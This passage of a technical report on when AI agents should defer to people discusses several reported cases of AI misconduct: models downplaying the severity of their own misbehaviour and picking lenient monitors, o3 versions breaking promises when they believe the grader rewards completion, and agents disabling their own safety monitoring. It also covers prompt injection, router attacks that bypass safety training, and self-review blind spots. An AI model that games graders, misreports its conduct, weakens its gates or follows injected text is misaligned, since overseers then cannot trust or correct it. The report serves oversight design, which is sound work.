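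This experiment did not test whether the acting run's activations hold private information about its errors. The estimates came from a separate run of the same model, which could read the code and the work so far but not those activations. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, come closer to testing this by comparing repeated attempts at the same task. In their example, an agent solves one task nine times out of ten and another only once in ten. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. Within either task its AUROC is 0.50, because every attempt gets the same score.

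Task difficulty is enough for deciding at the outset which tasks to hand over, and a separate rule can estimate it without seeing the run, but interrupting an agent partway through requires evidence about that attempt. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that early monitors, including probes on activations, had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task. Stopping a run early saved resources only once AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. The signal was stronger later in a run and for weaker agents. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports much higher figures for probes on small agents, including 0.86 after one round of a crafting game, but differences between tasks may account for some of that.

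An agent's most useful private information may be its plan, such as an intention to delete a database table once it has copied the data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the hypothesis that a model has better access than outsiders to its own intermediate plans and beliefs. The evidence so far concerns simpler kinds of behaviour, and it conflicts:

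- **For an advantage.** *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than a second model trained on the same record. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models that had given the same answers.
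- **Against one.** In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict each other's behaviour as well as their own. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage either, and the predictor's general ability mattered at least as much.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model could predict its behaviour by working out internally what it would do, without observing its own state. This makes little difference for deferral, because an agent that can predict that its next steps include a deletion can ask first, however it made the prediction.

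But an agent can know its plan and still be wrong about whether the plan is safe. It may intend to delete the old table because it wrongly believes nobody uses it, and a database administrator would be more likely to notice the mistake. An operator can also give a separate rule access to the plan by requiring the agent to write down its steps before it starts. The rule can then send any plan that includes a deletion to a person. The agent may not follow the plan it wrote, so the operator still needs a check on the deletion command itself.

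## Whether a model shares its own blind spots when it reviews itself

An agent that wrongly believes nobody uses a database table will probably approve its own deletion of that table, because it will review the deletion with the same false belief. Some systems escalate only the actions that a review rejects, so an error that the review misses never reaches a person.

If an agent errs on 10% of its actions and the review misses 20% of those errors, then 10% × 20% = 2% of all actions are errors that slip through. If the review misses 60% of the agent's errors, 6% slip through. The miss rate in this calculation is the rate on the errors that this particular agent makes, which can be very different from the rate on a general test set. Say a reviewer misses 10% of careless slips, such as a mistyped table name, and 90% of errors that rest on a false belief it shares with the agent:

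| | Slips | Shared false beliefs | Errors missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 errors in a test set | 70 | 10 | 7 + 9 = 16 | 20% |
| 80 errors by the agent | 30 | 50 | 3 + 45 = 48 | 60% |

The reviewer is equally good in both rows, but an operator who relied on the test set would expect a third as many errors to get through as actually do.

### Self-attribution bias

A model may also go easy on its own work when it has the knowledge to find the fault. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested for this in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one test, a model wrote a patch for a real software issue and rated how likely the patch was to be correct. The project's own tests then determined whether it worked. The researchers changed only where the patch appeared when the model rated it:

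| Format | Where the patch appears | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | In a user's message in a new conversation | 0.99 |
| Previous turn | In the model's own earlier reply | 0.92 |
| Same turn | In the same reply as the rating | 0.89 |

The model ranks a broken patch above a working one in about 1% of pairs when it reviews in a fresh context and 11% when it reviews in the same turn. Most of the increase came from higher ratings for broken patches, which a review is supposed to stop.

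In another test, Khullar and colleagues used code with planted comments, written as if by the project's maintainers, that told the model to do something insecure. They kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as their own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Large shifts towards more caution were five to ten times rarer than large shifts towards less. Letting the model reason more did not consistently reduce the bias. Every model showed the bias in some tasks, but the tests did not cover long tasks with many turns.

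The position of the patch in the conversation affected ratings much more than stating who wrote it. In a fresh context, average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of 10 whether the prompt attributed the patch to the same model, another model or nobody. An operator can therefore avoid most of the bias by copying the action into a new conversation for review. But asking a follow-up question in the old conversation is simpler and reuses computation the model has already done, so developers have a reason to do that despite the bias.

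Testing a self-review on stored examples from other models can miss the bias, which was strongest when a model rated something it had actually written. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5, its AUROC was 0.99 even in the formats that presented the patches as Claude's own. An operator who relies on such a test may therefore set an approval threshold that is too lenient for the agent's own patches.

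In this test, a fresh context did as well as a different model, with both reaching 0.99. Others have found much lower accuracy. The models that Kaddour and colleagues tested barely beat chance when they judged finished code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked recent coding models whether finished code was correct without saying who had written it, and the models were right 53% of the time. The gap between the formats is therefore better evidence than the 0.99 itself. A fresh context removes one source of error, but many others may remain on harder tasks.

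### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models miss their own mistakes because they lack the relevant knowledge or because they fail to use it. It placed the same mistake in two positions. In one version, a user's message contained a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the wrong answer appeared at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. A model that corrects the user's mistake but not the identical one in its own reply must have had the knowledge to correct both.

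Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (success when the mistake is the model's) / (success when it is the user's)

On school maths problems, 14 open models that don't reason before answering reached the right answer 88% of the time when the mistake was in the user's message and 18% when it was in their own reply. The blind spot is the relative drop between these averages, 1 − 18/88, or about 80%. Across all three sets of problems, it averaged 64.5%.

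The blind spot seems to come from training. Most of the example conversations used to train such models contain no corrections, so the models rarely encounter an answer that goes wrong and is then fixed. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89%, and fine-tuning one small model on about 5,300 examples with corrections reduced it by 76%. Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot. This is consistent with the finding that reasoning models still overrate their own patches, because Tsui measured whether a model recovers from a mistake that someone else inserted, while Khullar and colleagues measured how it rates work it has finished.

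An inserted mistake is usually one the model would not have made. Tsui therefore also collected errors that three small models had made and showed each model its own errors as if they came from a user. The models corrected only 4% to 11% of them. Many of these errors probably came from gaps in knowledge, which presenting the errors as a user's can't fill.

### What a fresh context leaves

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 reviews its own work better in a fresh session than in the session that produced it. The work consisted of 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Fresh-session reviews had an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for reviews in the original session, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, clearly worse than a fresh one, because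 it added more false alarms. The experiment's records are weak, since Song excluded one run whose findings may not have been genuine model output and couldn't fully verify the others. Because the errors were planted, the test also provides little evidence about false beliefs that the model holds.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) used the models' real errors. They had 37 models solve problems and check solutions, with each check in a separate prompt. Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the share of all solutions that are right. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems, and the checker accepts 90% of the right solutions and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of every 100 solutions, the checker accepts 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted solutions are right and the gain is 22 points. If the checker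 accepts 70% of the wrong solutions instead, the gain falls to 6 points.

Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checks by models of other families. Training in reasoning widened this gap. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check themselves while solving a problem, which leaves less for a later check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 models and in 1% to 2% of those by two older families. Checks also helped more in maths and logic, where a reader can follow the steps, than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

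Self-review can also be too strict. In a pilot study reported in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite review its own solutions to 100 olympiad maths problems in a separate call. Gemini rejected 85% of its wrong answers, but also 35% of its right ones. A reviewer from another model family, gpt-oss-20b, rejected 56% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones. When Gemini revised the rejected answers, its accuracy improved significantly only with the outside reviewer, from 52% to 64%.

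The comparison changes if rejected answers go to a person instead. The table assumes that the person is always right, that a review by a person costs $50 and that an error costs $200, as in the loan example:

| Reviewer | Answers sent to a person | Errors that slip through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 48 | $9,600 |
| Same model | 59 | 7 | $4,350 |
| Other family | 28 | 21 | $5,600 |
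| Everything goes to a person | 100 | 0 | $5,000 |

Self-review is the cheapest option here because a false alarm costs $50 and a missed error costs $200. The outside reviewer would be cheaper than self-review if an error cost less than about 2.2 times as much as a review. The outside reviewer was also at a disadvantage because Tanveer counted the 16% of its reviews that were unreadable as approvals.

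### Why a different model is not an independent one

A second reviewer helps most when it catches errors the first one missed. If the agent errs on 10% of actions and two reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, undetected errors make up 10% × 20% × 20% = 0.4% of actions. If the second reviewer instead misses 60% of the errors that got past the first, the figure rises to 1.2%.

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On the first, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Having the same developer raised agreement by only 2 percentage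 points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, after allowing for accuracy and other features. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

Smaller comparisons found no benefit from using a model from a different family. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), models with a shared origin agreed on 42.0% of their joint errors, and unrelated models agreed on 43.9%. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which had small models estimate unknown quantities, models from the same family also didn't make distinguishably more similar errors than models from different families.

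Accurate models often agree because they are both right, so a fair measure of similarity has to exclude the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they match on 91%, their agreement is 9 points higher than expected, out of a possible 18, which gives a similarity of 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure to use the models' probabilities and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Across 130 models, similarity rose with capability.

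Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of that correlation reflects real differences in quality, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, to be correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% versus 41%).

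Adding more models to a panel therefore brings little new information. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to 2.2. More judges with the same correlation could never push it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%.

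Models can agree and still be wrong, so their agreement is a weak reason not to defer. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those. The answers counted as correct were majority votes of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings. But models also share errors on questions with firmer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

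A reviewer's skill can matter more than whether it is a different model from the one that wrote the draft. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed drafts by Codex with GPT-5.5, fixing 26 failures and breaking 5 working drafts. When Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, it fixed 3 and broke 13. Codex did better with its own drafts, fixing 21 and breaking 6. Replacing Claude's self-review with a Codex review to get a second opinion would have made the code worse.

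Two different reviewers can still find more than one reviewer used twice. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song reused the 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of them, and one by Claude plus one by another model found 56.7%. That wasn't significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the second model may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than a different one.

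### Rules, tests and records of outcomes

A fixed rule that sends every table deletion to a person works whatever the agent believes about the table. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues for such checks on the grounds that models trained on similar data miss similar errors. But a rule covers only the dangers its author foresaw, and it also stops safe deletions.

Tests can check whether code is correct without relying on a model's opinion, but only if they don't repeat the model's misunderstanding. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that when a model writes tests after writing faulty code, the tests often treat the faulty behaviour as correct. These tests had a fault-detection rate of 14%, significantly lower than the rate for tests written independently of the code. Human programmers have a similar problem. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes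 a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written separately to the same specification failed together much more often than chance would predict.

Cuadron and Gupta measured how much a reliable outside check helps coding agents. They gave ten agents sequences of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the last. The agents usually submitted their work once their own tests passed, and a request built on an undetected mistake failed about twice as often. On average, the agents completed 51% of the sequences. This rose to 59% when hidden tests written by the project's developers triggered a single message that verification had failed, with no details of the fault, and the agent got one chance to repair its work. Most mistakes remained unrepaired, which suggests that an agent often needs someone else to take over after a failed check.

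A human reviewer has different knowledge from a model, but the two still miss some of the same problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on equal numbers of bugs that people had caught before the code was merged and bugs that were found only afterwards. Claude Opus 5 missed 20% of the bugs that people had caught and 36% of the bugs that people had missed. People and the model together would have caught 82% of the bugs, compared with 72% for the model alone.

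The table compares the remedies for an agent that wants to delete a table because it wrongly thinks nobody uses it:

| Remedy | How it could stop the deletion | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, fresh context | The deletion no longer appears as the model's own work | The model still has the false belief |
| Different model | It may know that another system reads the table | It may make the same assumption or be a worse reviewer |
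| Fixed rule | It sends every deletion to a person | The agent may empty the table with a command the rule doesn't cover |
| Outcome records | They show that earlier deletions of this kind caused failures | The first such error has no precedent |

Outcome records also let an operator measure the miss rate needed for the arithmetic. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a month, and the review correctly rejects 400 and approves the other 9,600. The operator follows up a random sample of 200 approved actions and finds that 12 or 13 were wrong, or about 6%. That implies about 600 errors among all the approved actions, so the review caught 400 of about 1,000 errors and missed 60%, even if it had missed only 20% on a test set. The follow-up should rely as far as possible on what happened after each action, such as a failed job or a customer's complaint, because an auditor who only rereads the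 action may miss the same errors as the reviewer.

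## Who can manipulate the deferral decision

The errors discussed so far are unintended. But an outsider may benefit from sending a case to the wrong decider, and training may teach an agent not to defer. The table shows how four sources of pressure affect the different designs.

| Source of pressure | Separate rule, jointly trained or post-hoc | Probe | Self-judged deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider who alters the input | Changes the rule's score | Changes the activations it reads | Changes the model's judgment |
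| Hostile text the agent reads while working | Matters only if the rule reads the text or uses the model's outputs | Changes the activations it reads | Changes the action and the decision to ask together |
| The agent's own arguments | Matter only if the rule reads them | May show up in the activations | May convince the agent itself |
| The training process | Acts through the cases and labels used to fit the rule | Acts mainly if developers train the model against the probe | Acts through the rewards that shape the model |

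### Altered inputs

*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks on a rejector that chooses between a model and several experts, all already trained. The attacker makes a small change to the input, such as to an image's pixels. An untargeted attack sends the case to any decider who will do worse on it, while a targeted attack sends it to a decider the attacker chooses. For example, a specialist paid per case could profit from receiving more cases.

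An attacker could also flood the reviewers with cases. A system that lowers its threshold when a backlog builds up would then let more loans through without review, including any the attacker cares about.

Montreuil and colleagues' defence, SARD, trains the rejector with the usual loss for choosing the right decider, plus a penalty if a small change to the input can greatly alter the gaps between the deciders' scores. For example, if the rejector gives the model a score of 2.0 and an expert 1.5, an attacker must shift the gap by more than 0.5 to reverse the choice.

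They tested SARD on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with three simulated experts. The third expert could recognize only a few classes, and the attacker knew this.

| Attack | Accuracy with an ordinary rejector | Accuracy with SARD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Untargeted | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Towards expert 1 | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Towards expert 2 | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Towards the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

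The defence loses 5.8 points when nobody attacks and gains 32.6 points under an untargeted attack. If all errors are equally bad, it is worth having only when attackers alter more than about 15% of cases. If attacks are rarer, it is worth having only when errors on the attacked cases are much worse than other errors.

On two other tasks, the defence barely reduced performance when there was no attack. In predicting house prices, both rejectors had an average error of 0.17 without an attack. When the attacker steered cases to the weakest expert, the error rose to 0.41 for the ordinary rejector and 0.18 for SARD. In finding and labelling objects in photographs, the ordinary system's score fell from 44.4 to 9.7 under an untargeted attack, and SARD's fell from 43.9 to 39.0.

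SARD also has a consistency guarantee, which assumes that training can choose among all functions. If the acting model is within ε₀ of its lowest possible error and the rejector's training loss is within ε₁ of its minimum, the system's loss under the worst permitted attack exceeds the best achievable loss by at most ε₀ plus a constant times ε₁. The best achievable loss may still be high, so the guarantee is compatible with the fall from 67.0% to 49.8% on CIFAR-100.

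The guarantee covers only changes up to a fixed size. It also assumes that the altered input misleads only the rejector, but an altered X-ray would normally reach the diagnostic model too. Montreuil and colleagues leave that problem to separate defences for each model. A later thesis, *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026), brings attacks and defences for learning to defer into one framework.

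### Attacks on language-model routers

An attacker can extend or rewrite a sentence, so it makes little sense to limit the size of a change to text as one would for pixels. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how such changes affect routers, the rules that choose which language model answers a query. It tested four routers that chose between GPT-4o and the weaker Mixtral-8x7B, with the threshold set so that each model received half the queries. The table shows the results for one router against two kinds of attacker, one that could see the router's scores and one that could not.

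| Attacker's aim | What the researchers measured | No attack | Scores hidden | Scores visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher cost | Maths questions sent to GPT-4o | 50.0% | 79.8% | 99.6% |
| Worse answers | Maths questions answered correctly | 38.0% | 18.7% | 15.1% |
| Weaker safety | Harmful requests that got a harmful answer | 42.8% | 63.7% | 73.4% |

The result in the last row occurs because Mixtral gave harmful answers to 76% of these requests, compared with about 10% for GPT-4o. A deferral rule can therefore bypass the stronger model's safety training by sending a request to another model.

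This router was the most vulnerable to the second and third kinds of attack. Another, built on Llama-3-8B, was hardly affected when attackers who could see its scores tried to lower the quality of answers. The figures for attackers without access may be too high, because the researchers prepared those attacks using the same four routers. Attackers could easily push all four towards the expensive model. In a system with human reviewers, this would correspond to flooding the reviewers with cases.

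Letting the four routers vote gave almost no protection, because attacks that worked on one tended to work on the others. Zhang and colleagues instead put a small filter in front of the router to compare each new query with ordinary ones. It detected over 99% of the attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of ordinary queries on average. It also flagged about 4% of the legitimate queries that the routers scored as hard, and these most need the stronger model.

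If attacks are rare, most flagged queries will still be legitimate, as with the probe for high-stakes conversations. An operator might therefore send flagged queries to a fixed default model instead of blocking them.

Zhang and colleagues then tested attackers who knew about the filter. Those who could see only the router's and filter's scores never succeeded. Those with full access succeeded 26% to 32% of the time, down from 86% to 99% without the filter. The 99% detection rate applies only to attackers who don't adapt to the filter.

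*Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (2026) describes a router that predicts each option's usefulness and security separately, then gives security more weight for sensitive queries. This would send harmful requests more often to models that refuse them. But the router estimates a query's sensitivity from its text, so an attacker could presumably try to disguise a sensitive query.

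*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends basing routing on information the application controls, such as the declared type of task, the customer's account and a fixed list of cases that need the safest treatment. It warns against giving untrusted text to a router that is allowed to relax its own rules. For example, a lender could take the size of a loan from its own records and send every loan above a limit to a person, whatever the applicant writes.

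Trusted information can't show whether a particular question is hard for the model, so most systems will still need a signal that depends on the text. One compromise is to let the text trigger extra reviews but never cancel one that the fixed rules require. An attacker could still waste reviewers' time but could not use the text to avoid a required review.

### Hostile text and the acting model

An agent also reads web pages, files and messages that its operator did not write. Attackers can plant text there that looks like an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Suppose an agent tidying a database finds a note claiming that a table is obsolete and that its owner has approved the deletion. If the agent believes the note, it will delete the table without asking, because it thinks it already has approval. One successful attack therefore both causes the harmful action and bypasses the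 check on it.

A gate is a separate component that reviews each proposed action before it runs and can allow it, block it or send it to a person. Suppose hostile text leads an agent to attempt 50 harmful actions. A gate that never reads the text and misses 20% of harmful actions lets 10 through. If the only check is the agent's own decision to ask, nearly all 50 go through, even if the agent usually asks when it should.

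The gate keeps this advantage only as long as the attack doesn't affect it. A language-model gate that reads the same note may also be misled. A post-hoc rule that uses the agent's stated confidence has a similar weakness, because the note also raises that confidence. Probes read activations that the note has already affected, and even harmless words can cause errors, as "emergency" did in the question about a food delivery.

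One advantage of the acting model here is that its input shows where an instruction came from, so a well-trained model may detect the attack and report it. A gate that receives only the deletion command cannot detect that a stranger's note prompted it.

The ordinary wording of a user's instructions has a large effect on how often agents ask questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users. On tasks that required an action, agents asked a question in 78% of the cases where the user wanted to review first, but in 16% of those where the user told the agent to act. The agents were right to respond to the user's wishes, but an attacker whose text passes for the user's instructions could presumably stop them from asking in the same way.

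### Whether models report on themselves

An agent that has misbehaved could still limit the damage by reporting it. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether models do this willingly. They gave four open-weight models tools for reporting their own misbehaviour to an AI or human monitor. The tasks included temptations to misbehave, such as a leaked answer to a science question. A separate judge, GPT-5, decided which cases deserved a report.

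When reporting was optional, the models made reports in only about 16% of the cases that deserved one. The figure rose to 87% when the instructions required at least one use of the tools, and to 147% when the models' evaluation depended on using them. At 147%, the models made more reports than there were cases deserving one, so pressure to report also produced many unnecessary reports.

The models also reported serious cases but described them as minor. Across all conditions, they reported 478 cases that the judge rated as medium or high severity, and labelled 474 of them low. No model ever used the label "high". These results differ slightly from Golchin and Wetter's conclusion that models never report serious misbehaviour. An operator who forwarded only the reports labelled medium or high would have seen at most four of the 478.

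When Golchin and Wetter let models choose between an AI monitor and junior, senior and lead human monitors, the models mostly chose the AI or junior monitor and almost never the lead. The researchers interpret this as a preference for leniency. The models' explanations typically cited the AI monitor's efficiency and the lighter burden on people. Neither reason was in the tool descriptions, but a model could still have inferred that a lead's time is more expensive, so the choices alone don't establish the motive.

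An agent's influence over deferral matters whether or not it intends to manipulate the decision. If it chooses its own reviewer and describes its own mistake, it affects who looks at the case and how urgent the case seems. The operator can avoid this by assigning the reviewer and judging severity from the action itself, such as the number of records it would delete. The reviewer should see the action and its context as well as the agent's summary. A separate gate that relies on the agent's explanation can be influenced in the same way, and the tests of self-attribution bias suggest that a model reviewing its own work may accept its own flawed justifications.

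A model may be much more willing to ask about a missing requirement than to report misbehaviour. Golchin and Wetter describe work by Lee and colleagues, in which training agents to report their own scheming through a tool reduced undetected scheming more than comparable outside monitors did. The low rates come from these four models without such training, and other models may behave differently.

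### How training affects asking

Training can discourage asking without anyone intending it. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for a task that passes its tests and 0 otherwise, and nobody is available during training to answer questions. If a guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 on average, while stopping to ask earns 0. Guessing is better than asking at any chance of success above zero, so the implied deferral threshold is zero.

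A penalty for wrong results raises this threshold, as in the training of the model that suggested diagnoses in emergencies. If the agent loses 3 points for a failed task, for example, acting raises its expected score only when its chance of success is above 75%.

Trinh and colleagues argue that current training has this fault, because it rewards completed tasks and responses people prefer but doesn't penalise an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. Their own reward for good questions needed a safeguard to stop the model from learning never to ask.

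The behaviour of recent agents is consistent with this argument. In *PersonaCUABench*, users often left requirements out of tasks that involved finding information. Only two models asked a question in more than 5% of those cases: GPT-6 Astra at 23.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 11.8%. Across all models, only 24% of the questions were about something the user had omitted, while 53% were about something the user had already stated, so rewarding agents for the number of questions they ask would not be enough. The benchmark didn't test why agents rarely ask, but it may be partly because they have limited ability to notice that something is missing.

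A reward for asking creates another risk, because the model may learn to ask only when it expects someone to grade it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found this kind of dependence in versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards. In one test, the model could complete a task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor:

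| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The experiment didn't test deferral. But a model like the later version might escalate reliably in an evaluation that seems to reward escalation, then proceed without asking in deployment if it believes that users reward finished work. Operators therefore shouldn't assume that an agent that scores well for asking in tests will also ask in deployment. They can check by comparing how often it asks about similar gaps in tests and in real tasks.

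A rule that engineers fit after training isn't itself trained to earn a reward, but training can still undermine it, because a signal can stop being informative once developers use it as a training target. Refitting the rule can also reinforce its mistakes. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* warns that routers trained on their own past decisions have the same feedback gap as systems that learn only from the cases they defer.

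### Keeping the gate out of the agent's reach

None of these precautions helps if the agent can change the gate. Coding agents often have permission to edit files and settings, which may include the gate's rules. An agent may weaken the gate without a hostile motive, either because it treats the gate as an obstacle to finishing its task or because it interprets a routine instruction as permission. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring during ordinary work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

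The agent should not have permission to change the gate's code, threshold or record of approvals. The same applies to the logs that an operator uses for audits, since an agent that can edit them can change the evidence about its errors. If an agent's job includes maintaining the gate's software, a person should approve those changes through a system that the agent doesn't control.

One way to achieve this separation is to run the check on the model provider's own computers. OpenAI's *misalignment monitoring* does this for some uses of its models and can stop some conversations automatically, depending on how the operator's software connects to the model. OpenAI warns that the monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate work, and advises operators to keep human approval for consequential actions. That approval is binding only if the agent lacks the credentials to act without it. For the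 database, this means the agent can request a deletion, but only the gate's account has permission to run it.

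## Who sets the threshold, and who can change it

Suppose the cost of a wrong loan decision rises from $200 to $1,000 while a review still costs $50. The lender's cost ratio goes from 4 to 20, and its threshold should move from 75% to 95%. On the ten invented loans from the first section, keeping the old threshold would cost $1,150, for three reviews and one error. The new threshold would cost $450, for nine reviews and no errors. How the lender changes the threshold depends on the design.

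| Design | How the lender gets from 75% to 95% | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly trained rejector | Retrain with the new costs in the loss, or move the cut-off of the finished system | The predictor may still suit the old costs |
| Post-hoc rule | Change one number | The signal has to be accurate near 95% |
| Probe | Change one number, or ask the developer to do so if the developer runs the probe | The same, plus access |
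| Self-judged deferral | Edit the prompt, or wait for the developer's next model if that fails | The model may not follow the prompt |

### Retraining or moving one number

A jointly trained system can have the cost of a review built into its training loss. When the lender's review cost falls from 0.25 to 0.05, on a scale where an error counts as 1, the new figure takes effect only after the system is retrained.

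Mozannar and Sontag's parameter α, which scales the classifier's term on examples the expert gets right, also changes how often the system defers. But it is a poor substitute for a penalty on deferral. Verma and Nalisnick point out that the loss is consistent only at α = 1. The size of the shift also depends on the expert. Suppose the expert's errors are unrelated to the correct label. If the expert is right 60% of the time, the system at α = 1 defers when the model's own chance of being right is 60% or less. At α = 0.8, that limit rises to 68%. If the expert is right 90% of the time, the same change in α raises the limit from 90% to above 100%, so the system defers every case, even those the model would handle better.

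Moving the cut-off after training is quicker. Mozannar and colleagues did this with a version of their 2023 loss that also trains the classifier on cases the expert gets right. The extra training gives up realizable consistency, so they tried different cut-offs on held-out data and kept the most accurate one. A lender could instead keep the cut-off that costs it the least.

However, changing the cut-off doesn't change the classifier. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) argue against joint training in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* because a specialised classifier does badly when the people it relies on are unavailable. The lender's change is in the safer direction because it sends more loans to reviewers. But if the ratio later fell back to 4, a system retrained for 20 might have to decide loans that its classifier hadn't learned to assess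 well.

With a post-hoc rule, the lender only has to change the threshold from 75% to 95%, as long as the signal is accurate in that range. If the lender has only 100 past cases with scores near 95%, its estimate of the true accuracy there has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The signal may also be too coarse. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained to state its confidence used only multiples of 10%. For such a model, any threshold above 90% accepts only answers with a stated confidence of 100%.

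### The thresholds models use by default

If the acting model decides for itself when to defer, it already has a threshold before the operator tells it anything about costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured these implicit thresholds in eight models from four families. The main tasks were to predict hotel cancellations, loan approvals, whether people would judge Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer.

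Each test had two turns, as in the loan example. The model made a prediction with a one-sentence reason, then saw the prediction again and chose whether to act on it or escalate.

How often a model escalates depends on its threshold and its estimate of its own accuracy. To separate the two, the researchers included an accuracy figure with each case, such as that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. They then fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rate against these figures. The implicit threshold is the accuracy at which this line crosses 50%, so a model with a higher threshold escalates more. The last column applies the cost formula in reverse.

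| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | None |

A threshold above 100% means that the line predicts escalation in more than half of cases even when the accuracy figure is 100%. Thresholds don't consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen model's threshold is 25 points higher than the smaller one's, but GPT-5-mini's is 38 points lower than the smaller GPT-5-nano's. Llama 4 Maverick, at 92%, and GPT-5-nano, at 91%, are closest to the 95% that the lender now needs.

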